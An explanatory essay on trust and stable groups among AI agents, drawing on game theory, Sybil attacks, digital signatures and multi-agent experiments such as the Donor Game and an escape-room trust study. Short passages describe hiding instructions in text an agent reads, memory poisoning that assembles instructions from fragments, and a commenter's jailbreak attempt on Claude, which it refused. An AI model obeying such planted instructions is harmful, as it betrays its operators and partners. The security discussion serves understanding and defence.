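# Can AI agents form stable groups that trust one another?

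## What a group of AI agents needs before its members can trust one another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps, such as searching files, running a program and using the result to decide what to do next. Many agents now work with other agents. Some groups have a handful of members with fixed roles, while others have a thousand or more that pass messages and divide up work with little formal organisation. Whether such a group can last, and whether its members have grounds to trust one another, depends on conditions that biologists, economists and computer scientists worked out well before language models existed.

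Trust here means relying on another agent at a risk to oneself without checking it, because of what one believes about it. An agent that reruns every calculation a colleague sends does not trust that colleague, even if the two work together smoothly. A group needs trust mainly when checking takes too much effort or comes too late. A stable group is a set of agents that keeps working together after individual members or sessions end.

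Trust between agents has become a practical question because agents now deal with agents that belong to other people. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes agents that carry out transactions and hand work to sub-agents across organisations, mostly without continuous human supervision. The methods for telling these agents apart have not kept up. According to figures the paper cites, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identity, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys (strings that a program sends in place of a password). When ten agents use one key, the log shows only the key, so a partner with a complaint cannot tell which agent was responsible.

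### What counts as the same agent

People rarely have to ask whether a colleague they meet on two successive days is the same person. The question does arise with AI agents, because the word "agent" covers several things, and some can change while others stay the same.

The *model* is the trained program, a large file of numbers called weights, and any number of copies can run at once. An *instance* is one running copy, with its own conversation and task. The *conversation* is the text in front of that instance, including its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of its own actions. The instance loses this text when the conversation ends or grows longer than the model can take in at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The usual remedy is a *memory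 file*, where one instance writes notes for later ones to read. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. The *handle* is the name an agent goes by in a group, and others may be able to copy it.

An agent can consist largely of such files. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A program inserts a text called the Card into every session, along with relevant passages from earlier sessions. The Card contains a fixed sentence of identity, eleven values and a description of how Ada speaks and reasons. None of this changes the model's weights, so the same files could be used with a different model. They could also be given to a second Ada, and nothing in them would identify either one as the original.

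Philosophers disagree about which of these things one is talking to. Hardware is a poor candidate because, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?*, a provider may process successive turns of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip serves many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, chooses the thread, a chain of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last, even if the provider switches to another model midway. Beckmann and Butlin prefer a single model within a single conversation, because a running model carries forward the internal results it computed for every earlier word as well as the visible text, and these connect its steps more richly than a transcript can. Jonathan Birch, whom they are answering, thinks the link between steps is so thin that he speaks of a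 "persisting interlocutor illusion".

A trading partner does not need to know whether an agent's mind persists, only whether what the agent did last week is a guide to what it will do today. Even the narrower question is hard. Pith, an agent that posts on the AI social network Moltbook, was moved by its operator from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, a model from a different company. Pith then posted that the change was like "waking up in a different body". An online essay, *AI identity is not tied to its model*, treats the post as a sign that agents identify with their context more than with their weights. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, found the post charming but reported that informed opinion favored play and confabulation, and wondered whether Pith had read somewhere how people describe Kimi.

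A commenter on the essay raised the more damaging objection that a model infers from context what its user seems to want, but training has already fixed what it will and will not do. The commenter had placed Claude Opus in a long racist conversation, produced together with a less restricted model, and then asked for a document that would lead to genocide. Claude refused, although the obvious continuation of the conversation was to comply. This is one anecdote, and the essay's author still held that context leaves wide room for variation. But if the commenter is even partly right, an operator who swaps an agent's model replaces much of what a partner had reason to rely on, even though the agent keeps its name and memories.

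Asking an agent who it is does little to establish trust, because the answer depends on its training. *The Artificial Self*, by Douglas and colleagues (2026), explores how models could conceive of their own identity and what each conception would mean for safety. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five such conceptions into five open-weight models, using 1,200 short dialogues for each, so that "I" meant the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. They then told each model about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked whether it was the same self. Without this training, the models said yes in fewer than 1% of responses. Models trained to identify with their weights said yes in 70% of responses, compared with 80% for those trained to identify with their goal, 83%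 for their preferences and 0% for the running instance. These results come from written scenarios rather than interactions between agents, so whether agents cooperate more readily with supposed copies of themselves still needs to be tested.

What a partner can and cannot notice is easier to see event by event.

| What happens | What carries over | What a partner sees who knows only the handle |
|---|---|---|
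| A session ends and there is no memory file | Model, instructions, handle | An old acquaintance that knows nothing of their past |
| The operator starts a second instance from the same files | Everything, up to the moment of copying | One agent, which may give two different answers |
| The operator puts another model under the old handle | Memory file, instructions, handle | The same name and the same stories |
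| Somebody edits the memory file | Model, handle | The same name, with an altered past |
| The agent takes a new handle | Model, instructions, memory file | A stranger |

### Why a second meeting matters

Game theorists study trust with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (cheat). If both cooperate, each scores 3. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two players who care only about their own score end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3. Two agents that review each other's code could face the same problem, because a careful review takes effort and each agent does best by receiving one and skipping its own.

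Now suppose that after every round there is a chance *w* that the same two meet again, and that both follow a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then never cooperate with it again. A player who goes on cooperating can expect

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

The first sum is at least as large as the second when *w* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A cheat gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round, so cheating brings no net gain if the pair can expect at least one more round. If *w* is 0.8, cooperation brings 15 points and defection 9. If *w* is 0.2, cooperation brings 3.75 and defection 5.25.

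The agents also must not know which interaction will be their last. If two players know that the tenth round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent that knows its session closes when the task is done is in a similar position, unless the other agents will know in the next session what it did.

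Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, applied this reasoning to living things. They studied a milder rule, tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player can alternate between defecting and cooperating against it, scoring 5, then 0, then 5, so cooperation needs a higher chance of another round, (5 − 3) / (3 − 0), or two thirds. Under either rule, a victim can answer a defection only if it can find the defector again and recognise it. Animals that recognise many individuals can keep up many cooperative relationships, while organisms that cannot must stay with the same partner. Axelrod and Hamilton noted that fish that clean parasites off other fish do so on reefs and coasts, where animals keep to a home range, and apparently not in the open sea.

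An agent without a memory file is worse off than the reef fish, because staying in one place does not help it. Even if it meets the same partner a hundred times, it treats each meeting as the first, so it cannot carry out a threat to stop cooperating, whatever the value of *w*.

The calculation describes players who care only about their own score, but an AI agent need not be like that. Developers train models to be helpful, and an agent may do honest work for a partner it will never see again. Such cooperation can sustain a group for some time. But it gives the partner only weak grounds for trust, because the agent's operator may have instructed it to get the best deal it can, and a first exchange of messages would not reveal this.

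### Names that cost nothing

A cheap pseudonym is a name that its holder can freely drop and replace. In a group that cooperates with every newcomer, a player can defect, return under a new name and defect again. It scores 5 in every round, while honest members who meet each other score 3. No value of *w* changes that, because the others can only punish a name that the player has already dropped.

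*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) concerns the early internet. One of its examples is Kim, supposedly a fifteen-year-old girl, who corresponded for months with an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. After the members found out that she had deceived them, many stopped posting, the group began to verify that people really were parents of premature babies, and some genuine newcomers stayed away.

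The remedy they analyse is to charge newcomers dues, in the form of a low score in their first round. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that established members defect against a newcomer in that round, while the newcomer cooperates anyway and scores 0. A member who cheats and comes back under a new name then scores 5 and 0 over two rounds, where an honest member scores 3 and 3. Honesty does at least as well when 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, which means *w* must be at least two thirds. This is the same threshold as for tit-for-tat, because there too the cheater's 5 is followed by a 0.

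Friedman and Resnick proved that a group can do hardly any better than this. In their model, players from a large population meet at random, everybody can read the full history of every name, and newcomers replace a fixed share α of the players after each round. The payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so the average is 1 if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. When names are permanent, players can cooperate in every round except for occasional mistakes. If players can take new names at will, the highest average payoff they can sustain is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 when a tenth of them leave each round. The proof covers α below 0.3, which means players stay for more than three rounds on average.

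Even a 5% loss matters because it falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In theory, the group could avoid this loss by cooperating with newcomers under the threat that a single defection would make everyone defect for good. Friedman and Resnick prove that this arrangement collapses as soon as one player makes a mistake or enjoys causing trouble, and in a large group somebody always does. Language models make mistakes often enough that groups of them would have the same problem.

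A group could also charge an entry fee, but a fee high enough to deter the rich would keep out the poor. This objection seems at least as strong for agents as it was for people, since agents' operators range from hobbyists to large companies.

### One party behind many names

One party can hold many names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, gave this problem its name. The paper considers computer networks that guard against dishonest members by storing a file on several machines, or giving several machines the same calculation, so that one bad machine does little harm. This protection fails if the several machines are really one. A group of agents has the same weakness if it takes votes, cross-checks its members' work or admits anyone whom enough members recommend.

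A group can try to detect invented members by giving each member a task that uses up resources, such as a computational puzzle with a short deadline. A single computer posing as five members must then solve five puzzles in the time allowed for one. Douceur showed that this gives little protection, because a party with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as a hundred members. And unless the group tests everybody at the same moment, even a modest computer can pass as one member, free up its resources and then pass as another.

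A group that relies on its members to vouch for newcomers can still admit false identities. If it accepts anyone whom three members recommend, three dishonest members can recommend as many invented ones as they like. A single attacker can also get false identities accepted if the honest members run their tests at different times. In a group of 100 honest members, it can show a different false identity to each set of three, collect three recommendations for each, and get 33 of them accepted. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

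In 2002, computers used extra identities to deceive, but running extra instances is normal for AI agents, since an operator can start another copy whenever it has spare computing power. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware. Even honest copies cause a version of the problem. If ten instances of one model agree on an answer, they may all have made the same mistake, so a group is wrong to count them as ten separate opinions.

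### What hashes and signatures prove

Cryptography offers tools that help with recognition. One is the *hash*, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a different one, and nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. If an agent publishes the hash of its memory file on Monday, anyone who receives the file on Friday can check that it hasn't changed, but not that its contents are true.

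A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everybody. A program computes the signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key produced the signature, and no one can forge it without the private key. Douceur mentions the hash of a public key as a straightforward form of identity. If an agent signs its messages, a partner can confirm that today's message comes from the key it dealt with last week, whatever name the message carries. Each message should include a date or serial number so that a third party can't pass off an old one as new.

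A valid signature does not show that the signer is honest. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The same weights can give different outputs for the same input, and an outsider can change an agent's conduct by hiding instructions in text it reads, without touching its model or key. Sailesh Mishra and Sean Morgan of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, describe a slower version of this attack, in which harmless-looking fragments enter an agent's long-term memory at different times and later combine into a working set of instructions. The agent's key would stay the same, so a partner could not detect the attack by checking it.

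A signature cannot show that only one party holds the signing key. An agent's human operator usually has access to the key, and so does every copy of the agent that starts from the same files. Secrets such as keys can also leak. Platformer reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz found a badly configured Moltbook database that exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens. These tokens are a kind of password rather than signing keys, but anyone who copies either one can act as its owner.

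Since anyone can generate any number of key pairs, signatures alone don't stop people from taking new pseudonyms or mounting Sybil attacks. To address this, Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted intermediary sign only one new public key per person for each community, so members can shun any name that lacks its signature. In their analogy, the applicant seals a letter containing the chosen name in an envelope with carbon paper, and the intermediary signs the outside, which copies the signature onto the letter. The intermediary therefore knows who has obtained a name but not which name it is. To do the same for agents, it would have to count operators rather than instances, because the number of instances has no natural limit. It would also have to know who the operators are, which would be difficult in an open network.

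### Five questions to ask of any group

1. **Do the members meet again?** What counts is the chance of another round with the same partner, and whether the agents know in advance when the last one comes.

2. **Do they recognise one another?** A handle may be enough in a closed group where one operator assigns the names. In an open one, others can copy it.

3. **Do they remember?** The memory can be the agent's own file or a record of past conduct that third parties can read, which is what reputation means. A public record also allows indirect reciprocity, cooperation with those who are known to have cooperated with others. Either way it matters who can edit the record.

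4. **Can they verify?** Identity verification is proof, hard to fake, that a message or action comes from the agent it names. It should also be clear what the proof attaches to, since a key may belong to a person, a company, a single instance or a thousand copies.

5. **Can they exclude?** Exclusion deters cheats only if coming back under another name costs something. A group also has to decide what to do with an honest member that made a mistake, or it will shut out its own members one after another.

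## The Donor Game: reputation among strangers

In a large group, two agents may deal with each other only once, so neither can repay the other. They can still cooperate through indirect reciprocity, by helping those known to have helped others. Biologists worked out in the 1990s when this kind of cooperation can last. Researchers have since tested whether language models can do it, often with the Donor Game, in which one player can give something up so that a stranger receives more than the player gave.

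### When it pays to help a stranger

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied a population whose members meet in random pairs. One member, the donor, can give up a payoff *c* so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger payoff *b*. Each player has an image score, which rises by one when it helps and falls by one when it refuses. In one simulation, 100 players started with different rules about whom to help. Each had about 2.5 meetings per generation, so hardly anyone met the same partner twice, and players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, all players helped anyone whose score was zero or higher.

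To find the exact condition, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the record to good or bad, depending only on what a player did the last time it was a donor. Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and suppose that donors help anyone whose record is good or unknown. After each round there is a chance *w* of another, in which a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient. A player who refuses to help saves *c* but carries a bad record until it next acts as donor. Before then it will be a recipient *w*/(2 − *w*) times on average, and each time it loses *b* with probability *q*. Refusing therefore does not pay if

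*q* × *b* × *w*/(2 − *w*) > *c*.

When the game is likely to go on for a long time, *w* is close to 1 and the condition becomes *q* > *c*/*b*. The chance of knowing a stranger's record must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit.

If a donor gives up 1 unit (*c*) and the recipient gets 2 (*b*), the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record (*q*) must be above one half for cooperation to be stable, and higher still in shorter games. The average number of rounds has to exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*), which is 3 rounds if donors know every record, 5 if they know three quarters of them and 11 if they know 60%.

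This condition is hard to meet in large groups. When about ten onlookers saw each meeting and nobody else heard of it, cooperative rules made up 90% of rules in a population of 20, 47% in one of 50 and 18% in one of 100.

Image scoring also has a flaw, because a donor who refuses to help a cheat lowers its own score. Players who help everybody avoid this loss, and they do as well as careful players while cheats are rare. The number of players who help everybody can therefore drift upwards until cheats can exploit them. In Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed in this way. Later theorists proposed norms under which refusing somebody with a bad record leaves one's own record clean. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) recount in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that eight such norms can keep cooperation stable when records are simply good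 or bad. To apply them, a donor has to know what the recipient did and to whom.

### Ten generations of agents

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop such norms without instruction. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which their developers have long since replaced.

Each run starts with 12 agents that all use the same model. Every agent gets a name such as 1_3, an explanation of the game and 10 units of a resource, then writes a one-sentence strategy for itself. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents. One agent in each pair gives away as much as it likes, and the other receives twice that amount. In the next round, every agent switches roles and gets a new partner. The agents do not know how many rounds there will be, so they cannot plan to cheat in the last one.

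Before deciding, a donor sees the recipient's name, its holdings and a short record of past donations. In the paper's example, agent 2_4 meets 1_3 in round 4. It reads that 1_3 gave 60% of its holdings to 1_2 in round 3, that 1_2 gave 50% to 1_10 in round 2, and that 1_10 gave 50% to 1_11 in round 1. Only the first item describes 1_3's own giving, and the second helps 2_4 judge whether 1_2 deserved the donation. Vallinder and Hughes write that no two agents meet twice, which cannot be quite right for 12 agents over 12 rounds, as each has only 11 possible partners. But the prompt does not list the donor's own past dealings, so an agent could hardly have acted on a second meeting.

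The six richest agents survive to the next generation, and six new agents replace the others. The new agents' prompt contains the survivors' strategies and final scores as advice, which they adapt into their own strategies. This goes on for ten generations. The measure of cooperation is the average holding at the end of a game. The average stays at 10 units if nobody gives anything and reaches 30,720 if every donor gives everything, with half the agents ending with 61,440 units and the other half with none.

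In a second version, donors could also punish recipients by giving up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Vallinder and Hughes ran each version five times with each model.

| Model | Average holdings over ten generations | Change in average donation per generation, best run | Encounters in which donors punished | Holdings when punishment was possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
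| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose, thanks to three of the five runs | +4.35% | 0.06% | Higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Several runs rose and then crashed | +1.23% | 14.29% | Much lower |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% | 1.65% | About the same |

All three models met the conditions for cooperation under Nowak and Sigmund's rule. From the second round on, every donor knew what the recipient had last done, so *q* was 1, and 12 rounds is four times the minimum. The rule assumes gifts of a fixed size, so it fits this game only roughly. It also describes a group in which most members already reward good records. Nowak and Sigmund found that if too few members do this at the start, defectors win. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a similar threshold among the Claude agents. In the two runs that failed, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its holdings on average, and in the three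 that succeeded it gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that cooperation can either succeed or fail with the same model under the same rules.

The strategies grew more elaborate over time, especially Claude's. One Claude agent in the tenth generation gave 62% of its holdings in the first round. It then set each gift by averaging the three donations in the record, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own, and adding 19 percentage points. For the record of 1_3 above, this comes to a gift of about 77%, before some small adjustments. A recipient that had given nothing would still get 25%. GPT-4o agents became more cautious. One in the first generation opened with a gift of 20%, and one in the tenth opened with 6%.

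When Vallinder and Hughes limited the record to the recipient's own last donation, Claude's gains shrank and Gemini's disappeared. The agents may have used the longer record to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones, or just to estimate how generous the group was.

It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from reputation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make any strategy it rewrites more generous, donations will rise even if generous agents gain nothing from their reputation. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot separate this effect from that of reputation. Separating them requires running the same process without selecting the winners, a control that *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds in a different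 game.

The results on punishment are weaker still. In experiments with people, the option to punish at one's own expense often supports cooperation. Groups of Claude agents ended richer when they could punish, but they did so in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. The threat alone may have been enough, or the difference may be due to chance, since the five runs varied widely. The Gemini agents punished often, which left everyone poorer.

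More recent evidence on punishment is also discouraging. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a public goods game, in which members pay into a common pot and can then pay to fine one another. The fines did not increase cooperation at any scale tested. The models tended to fine members who had contributed more, so they were not enforcing a norm of contributing. They were not taking revenge either, because the fines an agent received in one round had almost no effect on those it imposed in the next.

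### Did the differences between models last?

Other researchers have tested direct reciprocity, cooperation with those who cooperated with you, by having models play many rounds with the same partner. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used models even older than those in the Donor Game, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. It became more forgiving when told that other players sometimes make mistakes.

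In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the large models played only fixed programs, once per pairing, while the small ones also played each other. Among the other large models, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Among the small ones, Anthropic's two Haiku models cooperated 39% to 40% of the time.

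So differences between models persisted, but a developer's older models were a poor guide to its newer ones. Small OpenAI models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash). Anyone who had learned to rely on an agent running GPT-4o Mini would have been wrong to keep relying on it after an upgrade to GPT-5 Nano.

Models with similar average cooperation rates can also differ in when they cooperate. All the players knew that the tenth round was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than half the time through round nine, then defected in every tenth round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of tenth rounds. A partner who had watched either model for the first nine rounds would have seen much the same mostly cooperative behavior.

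The ranking of models also depends on the method. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, turned these into programs and let groups of 12 evolve. GPT-5.4 Mini did best, whereas OpenAI's model had come last in the Donor Game. When GPT-5.4 Mini first criticised and revised its own strategies, the cooperative ones took over the whole group in 70% of runs that started with equal numbers of each kind.

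Every model did worse when agents made errors. Without errors, aggressive strategies took over 2% to 27% of the groups that started with equal numbers, depending on the model and the prompt. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, they took over 14% to 40%. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites work by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models produced worse outcomes for the group, but leaves open whether group size or the kind of selection explains the difference.

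### Gossip and reputation scores

In the Donor Game the program tells each donor what its partner did. Two groups of researchers have instead let agents tell one another.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a donation game in which no pair meets twice and the recipient may post a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. They proved that selfish players do not cooperate if the last round is known in advance, even if all conduct is public. They also do not cooperate in an endless game if only the donor and recipient see what happened. Public messages make cooperation possible in an endless game if players give enough weight to the future, but they do not guarantee it, because a group in which everyone refuses to donate is also stable.

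Eight models played the endless version. Without messages, six of them never cooperated, including all four that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 36% of the time although it had nothing to gain. With messages, cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode reached 100%. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had reported that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. Zhu and colleagues suggest more hopefully that such models follow their incentives and cooperate when a good reputation benefits them. If so, the group's safety depends on getting the incentives right, whereas a model that cooperates out of habit may keep cooperating even when the incentives are wrong.

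Gossip also worked fairly well when some agents lied. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always refused to give, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the liars because they compared the messages with their own experience. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents could only send a 1 or a 0, with no agreement on which was good.

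Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave 20 GPT-4o Mini agents a fuller reputation system. Each agent keeps a description and a score from −1 to 1 for every partner, can gossip about them, and decides whom to stay in contact with. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated in 93% of choices with the full system and 9% without it. They cooperated in 90% without gossip, and in 46% with gossip but no scores. Gossip probably added little because these agents could return to partners they already knew. It may also have been too kind to be a useful warning, since about 90% of the gossip in the study's energy-saving scenario was positive.

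### Who keeps the record

Real groups are unlikely to have a single log that everyone reads. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites theoretical work by Hilbe and colleagues in which some of the eight stable norms stop working once members hold private, noisy records that diverge. Even agents that agree on what happened may disagree about whether it was right. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) compares the norms that models use to judge players in a donation game. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments stayed consistent when the names and settings in the story changed, while Grok 2's shifted. Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, led to only moderate cooperation but worked almost as well without a central public record.

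The experiments also assume that agents' names are genuine. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, the program uses its own log to report what 1_3 gave to 1_2, and no agent can alter that report or impersonate another. Zhu and colleagues let agents lie about conduct, which is closer to conditions on an open network, but an agent still could not escape its record by returning under a new name. These games therefore test whether agents use reputations well, but not whether they could establish reliable ones.

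Letting agents change their names easily would undo much of what they learned. The tenth-generation Claude agent described above gives 62% in the first round, when nobody has a record, but 25% to a partner that gave nothing last time. If it treated later newcomers like first-round partners, a cheat could more than double its income by changing its name after every refusal to give.

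## The escape-room experiment: trust earned from one partner's record

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), by Yujiao Chen of MIT, tests whether agents will rely on a partner at a risk to themselves. Four agents have to escape from a room, and each can either spend resources to check a teammate's work or stake its survival on that work. The Donor Game could not test this because its agents had nothing to check.

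### The rules

The password to the exit has four parts, and each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle. Each agent knows one puzzle and its answer. For the other three parts, it sees only a public entry listing the agents who endorse an answer, without the answer itself.

In each round, an agent can pass, check or volunteer. To check one part of the password, an agent spends one of its four coins to see the puzzle, then solves it. If its answer matches the existing entry, the game adds the agent's name to that entry. Otherwise, the game creates a rival entry for the same part. An agent that volunteers submits a whole password by choosing one entry for each part, including entries whose contents it has never seen.

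A correct password frees every agent still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the others score zero.

Three of the agents, A, B and C, run on the same model. The fourth, D, is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a schedule Chen fixed beforehand.

These rules make trust attractive. Suppose an agent with four coins is sure of every part except D's, which it thinks is wrong with probability *x*. If it volunteers without checking, it can expect 4(1 − *x*) coins. Checking D's part first uses up the round and leaves it with three coins. If nobody else volunteers in that round, it also has a one-in-four chance of being eliminated, so it can expect only 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 coins. In that case, checking is worthwhile only if *x* is above 7/16, or about 44%.

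### Why Chen counts checks

What agents say about their trust in a partner is a poor guide to how they behave. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 a psychological questionnaire about trust in a partner, had them play investment games, and tested how easily the partner could persuade them. A few rounds of friendly conversation considerably raised GPT-4o's stated trust in its partner. The correlation between the models' stated trust and the behavioral measures ranged from weak to strongly negative.

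The alternative, treating trust as reduced checking, comes from evolutionary game theory. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) introduced players that check a partner's every move at first, then only occasionally once it has cooperated for long enough. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to a wider range of games and argue that it measures trust separately from cooperation.

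In one version, the trusting player checks every round until its partner has made three more cooperative moves than defections, and then checks with a probability of one quarter. Over 50 rounds with a faithful partner, this takes about 15 checks, compared with 50 for tit for tat. A partner can exploit this strategy by cooperating until it is trusted and then always defecting. It cheats for about four rounds on average before a check exposes it, or about 21 rounds if the trusting player checks only 4% of the time. In the simulations of Perret and colleagues, trusting players did well even when these exploiters were present. Trusting players also overlooked some accidental defections that would have set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other.

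Some models check a lot whoever their partner is, so the number of checks alone doesn't measure trust. Chen therefore ran every model under two conditions, one where the agents carried a running summary from game to game and one where they had no memory of earlier games. The model, the prices and the type of puzzle were the same in both, so the difference in checking reflects what the agents learned from their history. Chen takes this difference as the measure of trust.

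| Model | Checks per game without history | Checks per game with a reliable D | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% |

The counts cover the three model-run agents together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also cut their checks by roughly 60% or more, while GPT-5.4 Mini, like Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no clear reduction. The comparison with the memoryless copy matters because GPT-5.1 checked less than half as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash before either had any history. Judged by raw counts alone, GPT-5.1 would have seemed to trust partners it knew nothing about.

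The two models that formed little trust are the smaller ones, and small models can fail to use a record even when they are given one. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained two models with about three billion parameters to answer questions with the help of two peers, one that had been right in every earlier round and one that had always been wrong. They then tested the models with the roles reversed, so that the reliable peer gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. When the models could read the peers' reasoning, their accuracy changed by between −5.4 and +2.7 percentage points, so they were mostly judging the answers in front of them. Untrained models did better when they first had to write a profile of each peer based only on its history. On programming questions where peers gave only their answers, this raised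 one model's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is presumably much larger than these models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### When the partner fails

The agents have to infer that D was wrong from two conflicting entries for the fourth part, or from the death of a volunteer, because no message tells them. Chen tested five schedules of failure, each lasting eleven games, and found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at D's part. In Chen's account, the two Claude models became more cautious towards the whole team, including agents who had done nothing wrong.

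Chen's detailed figures for the Claude models are less clear-cut. The table covers only games in which D was right, so it shows how much undeserved suspicion D faced. If checks were spread evenly over the teammates, 33% would fall on D's part.

| Games in which D was wrong | Opus 4.6: checks per game | Opus 4.6: share on D's part | Sonnet 4.6: checks per game | Sonnet 4.6: share on D's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
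| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

After a single failure, Opus checked everybody more, with checks rising from about 0.2 to 0.5 per game on D's part and from about 1.2 to 1.6 on the other parts. But after two or three failures at the start, all the extra checks went to D. Sonnet's total number of checks hardly changed in four of the five schedules, and after two early failures it mainly shifted its checks from the others to D. The difference between models that watch the culprit and models that suspect everyone may therefore depend partly on how much evidence points to the culprit.

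One failure did not wipe out trust. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.1 all still checked significantly less after it than their memoryless copies did.

Chen also found that trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and that two failures in a row did more lasting damage than two spread apart. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Opus put 53% of its later checks on D's part, compared with 37% when D failed in games 1 and 5. Sonnet's figures were 57% and 24%, and it also put 24% of its checks on a D that never failed. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Sonnet's results fit the pattern but Opus's did not. The averages for that schedule include three games before D had failed, which may hide some of the damage.

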